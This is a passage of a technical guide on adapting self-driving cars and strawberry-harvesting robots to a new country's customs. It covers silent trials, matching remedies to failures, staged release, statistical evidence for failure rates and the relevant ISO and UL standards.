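The prediction has to come from local data. Suppose stopping at a crossing loses 5 seconds, and a conflict with a pedestrian is as bad as losing 100 seconds. The local driver stops, but the policy would have carried on. If 20% of pedestrians in the target country step out, carrying on has an expected loss of 0.20 × 100 = 20 seconds, so Δ is 20 − 5 = 15. A predictor built on data from home, where 1% step out, would put that loss at 1 second, making Δ −4 and the policy look safer than the local driver.

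Counting disagreements can also mislead. If local drivers give way in 70% of encounters, a policy that gives way at random 70% of the time will disagree with them in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of encounters. A policy that always gives way will disagree in only 30%, although its behaviour is less like theirs. A developer would do better to compare how often the policy and the drivers give way in the same kind of situation, and to run a silent trial at home to learn the usual level of disagreement. Local drivers can then review the disagreements without knowing which choice was the machine's. They will find some where the policy was wrong, some where the driver broke the law, and some where either choice was fine.

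On the farm, a worker can push the robot along a row in the morning while it marks the fruit it would pick. Local pickers then work the row as usual. If most of the marked strawberries are still on the plants in the evening, the robot picks too early for this farm. During the morning trip, the robot can also log whether it would have braked for each picker it met.

The pickers should also grade the robot's work. They can judge a crate that mixes fruit picked by the robot with fruit picked by colleagues, without knowing which is which. Blind grading helps because some pickers may hesitate to criticise the machine in front of their employer, and others may fear for their jobs. They should review the robot's movements in the row separately, because that review can't be blind.

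Silent trials have some direct support. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested software upgrades for embodied agents (AI systems that control a body, such as a robot's). Silent trials revealed an average of 17 cases of drifting policy behaviour and 8 of unstable retrying per repetition that isolated tests had missed. However, the agents didn't move to another country.

Silent trials have the same main weakness as replayed logs, because the people nearby respond to the local driver and not to the policy. The trials also can't reveal whether the policy's small errors would build up, since the driver keeps the car in familiar situations.

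### 5. Match the remedy to the failure

By now the developer should know which failures matter and have a fair idea of their causes.

| What the trials show | Remedy | Car | Harvesting robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| It breaks a written rule | A check that overrides unlawful plans | Give way wherever the traffic code requires it | Follow the farm's written rule on machines near people |
| It can't handle the layout | Local maps and self-play | Practise on simulated local streets | Practise on simulated local rows |
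| It misjudges what people expect | Local demonstrations, or recalibration with a small sample | Record careful local drivers at crossings | Record local workers driving carts among pickers |
| It applies the wrong standard | A changed setting outside the learned policy | Adjust the preferred following distance | Raise the ripeness threshold from 70% to 90% |
| Its equipment or detector doesn't fit | New hardware or newly labelled images | Add local signs to the sign detector | Label images of the local variety |
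| The cause is unclear, or the remedy fails | A narrower operational design domain | Avoid crossings without traffic lights | Enter only empty rows |

The reliability of a rule check depends on how accurately developers translate the law into software. *Framing Rules of the Road Compliance for Driving Automation Systems* (2026) notes that human drivers rely on simplified handbooks, experience and social norms when driving in another jurisdiction, while an automated system needs explicit logic for every legal requirement that applies to it.

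Map-based self-play has worked in simulation, and Wang and colleagues found that rough estimates of traffic density were good enough for it. However, the policy may keep the customs of its source country. Local demonstrations can teach local customs, although the best-known results come from the companies themselves. These demonstrations can also teach bad habits, so somebody has to remove the unlawful examples before training.

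Narrowing the operational design domain is the most dependable choice, because the robot no longer has to handle the difficult situation. The developer has to define the limit by conditions the robot can detect. *Road Vehicles* (2022), a draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives the example of a system that may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. A limit of 20 km/h near crossings without traffic lights would have the same form. "Avoid places where drivers are polite" would not work, because the car can't detect those places.

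In the example, the developer adds a rule check to the car for pedestrians who are already crossing, and uses local demonstrations to teach it how early to slow down for those who are waiting. The developer gives the robot a new ripeness threshold and a separate system that stops it for people. Both then go through another silent trial, because any change to a policy can alter behaviour that was fine before.

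### 6. Release in stages

At first, the car should drive slowly, on a few streets and with a supervisor who can take over. In the initial road tests in *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), a safety layer limited the car to 15 km/h, although its policy could command up to 35 km/h. The supervisor should be a local driver. Someone from the source country would expect pedestrians to wait, as the drivers who trained the car did, and would take over too late.

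A good supervisor also prevents failures that the developer needs to know about. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company simulated what would have happened if the person had not taken over. Waymo did not consider simulation or road driving sufficient on its own. The simulation needs a model of how other people would have reacted, and that model has to fit the target country.

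Software that detects unfamiliar situations is useful, but it can miss a change in custom. It may flag a type of vehicle that is new to the car, but it will probably not flag a pedestrian at the kerb, who looks the same in both countries even where the custom differs. The developer should therefore also monitor how people react to the robot, including how often drivers behind it brake hard or sound their horns and how often pedestrians jump back. On the farm, the developer should monitor how often pickers hurry out of the way and how much fruit the packing station rejects.

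The robot also needs a safe fallback for when it reaches its limits. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) explains that when a car can no longer meet the requirements of its domain, it must switch to a degraded mode or bring itself into a lower-risk state called a minimal risk condition. This often means stopping, but the safest place to stop can depend on local custom. For example, a hard shoulder is a poor choice where motorcyclists use it as a lane. The harvesting robot should stay where it is and hold its arm still, since a picker may be standing behind it.

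The developer should set the conditions for stopping the trial before it starts, while nobody is under pressure to explain away bad results. Suppose the trial stops if the car has four conflicts in its first 1,000 encounters at crossings, counting every necessary takeover as a conflict. If the car's true rate is one conflict in 1,000 encounters, the chance of stopping the trial needlessly is about 2%. If the rate is ten in 1,000, the chance of stopping it is about 99%, typically after about 400 encounters. If 20% of pedestrians step out, a car that still held its speed past them would probably reach the limit on its first day. Any serious injury should halt the trial at once.

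### How many clean encounters are enough?

If a robot's true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

Showing that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure, or about 4,700 if there is one failure. Each kind of encounter needs its own count, because 3,000 successful crossings are no evidence about merging.

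If each car passes waiting pedestrians 50 times a day, ten cars reach 3,000 encounters in six days. If each car meets only one driver a day who flashes headlights to offer it the right of way, the same ten cars need 300 days. A failure rate of one in 1,000 at crossings would still give each car one failure every 20 days. That may be tolerable if a failure means that somebody brakes harder than they would like. To show that fewer than one crossing encounter in a million ends in an injury, the ten cars would need more than 16 years to complete three million encounters without one. A local trial can therefore reveal frequent conflicts but can't prove that serious injuries are rare.

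Independence rarely holds. The same commuters use the same crossing every morning, a parked van can block the view for a week, and cars with identical software make identical mistakes. Suppose the 3,000 encounters come from 30 crossings, with 100 at each, and results at the same crossing have a correlation of 0.05. A rule of thumb from survey sampling divides the total by

1 + (100 − 1) × 0.05 = 5.95

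That leaves the equivalent of about 500 independent encounters and an upper bound of six in 1,000. Spreading the trial over more crossings, hours and weeks helps more than repeating it at the same places and times. If the developer changes the policy, earlier encounters no longer fully count as evidence.

The harvesting robot has less time. If it meets people 40 times a day over 36 working days, a season gives 1,440 encounters, enough for an upper bound of about one in 480 at best. Those encounters also have to cover early and late fruit, wet and dry ground, and more than one crew. Staged encounters with a dummy can add to the total, but a dummy doesn't behave like a picker who expects the machine to stop.

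Developers may want to count failure-free driving at home as evidence of safety abroad. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much such evidence can contribute when there is reason to believe that the new conditions are no worse. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer in the same city, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter scenarios without failure can replace about 120 from summer. If the car has also completed 200 summer scenarios without failure, adding the winter ones raises confidence from 84% to 90% that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Further winter driving adds almost nothing.

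When a robot moves abroad, "no worse" is often in doubt. In the example, twenty times as many pedestrians step out in the new country, so the car's incident-free crossings at home shouldn't count as evidence, though home evidence about its brakes might.

### What do the technical standards add?

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken, such as when a car faithfully reproduces a custom from the wrong country. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021), written before the standard was published, said it was unclear whether the standard would cover even obedience to traffic rules. The paper therefore proposed separate tests of behaviour based on Singapore's rules and traffic. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 document, extends ISO 21448 to the particular failures of machine learning, according to UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems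 in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence*.

UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes the standard's definition, under which the argument must hold "for a given application in a given environment". A safety case written for one country therefore doesn't automatically cover another. The standard includes long lists of points to consider, and UL, the American organisation that publishes it, expects design teams to add whatever their operational design domain requires. A developer can include the assumptions from step 2 even if no listed point covers them. But UL sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, so a company could list a custom and test it badly, and whoever assesses the safety case would have to notice.

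ISO 34503 provides a common way to describe an operational design domain. ISO's 2022 draft distinguishes the domain that a system can handle from the target operational domain, the real conditions where it will work. A developer moving a system abroad has to close the gap between the two. The draft divides a domain into scenery, environmental conditions and moving elements, and Connected Automated Driving's *New ISO standard for the safety of self-driving vehicles* (2023) reports three such categories in the published standard. Custom is not one of these categories, and the draft places the behaviour of other road users in the test scenarios.

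Developers may add attributes to the draft's list if they give an objective measurement for each. For example, they would have to replace "drivers usually give way" with something like "at least 80% of drivers stop for a person at the kerb". This requirement is useful because someone then has to count how many drivers stop.

The relevant standard for the harvesting robot is ISO 18497. Its first part, *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (ISO, 2024), sets out design principles for autonomous farm machines and guidance on what manufacturers should disclose about safe working practices and remaining risks. Part 3 covers keeping a machine inside its operating zone, and Part 4 covers checking that it meets the principles. The information on working practices is the natural place to explain whether the robot will wait for pickers. But a warning in a manual is a weak remedy if the pickers formed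 their habits around other machines.

Of these documents, only Koopman and Fratrik's checklist clearly names social norms, and it is a research paper that nobody has to follow.

### What remains possible without local data?

Even without any recordings, a developer can read the traffic code, buy a map and train through self-play. The developer still needs to know how local people behave, and can learn some of this by counting for an afternoon. If an observer watches 100 people waiting as a car approaches, and 20 of them step out, the true share is probably between 12% and 28%. That range is imprecise, but it rules out the 1% that the car learned in its home country. The developer can simulate the whole range and keep only policies that do acceptably well throughout it.

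Where even that is impossible, the robot should act in a way that works under either custom. A car that slows from 50 to 20 km/h for the last 30 metres before an occupied crossing loses a little over 3 seconds, plus the time lost in braking and speeding up again. From 20 km/h, it can stop within about 8 metres, so it can wait if the pedestrian steps out and drive on if the pedestrian waves it through. This slows the journey and makes drivers behind impatient.

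If the harvesting robot arrives before any fruit is ripe, its developer can still measure the rows, ask the buyer for a ripeness standard, collect any photographs growers have of last year's crop, and agree with the pickers on who gives way when they and the robot meet. In its first season, the robot could work only in rows without people and leave any fruit of uncertain ripeness for the pickers, while its cameras record which ones they take. It would harvest little that year, but the developer would have local data for the next season.
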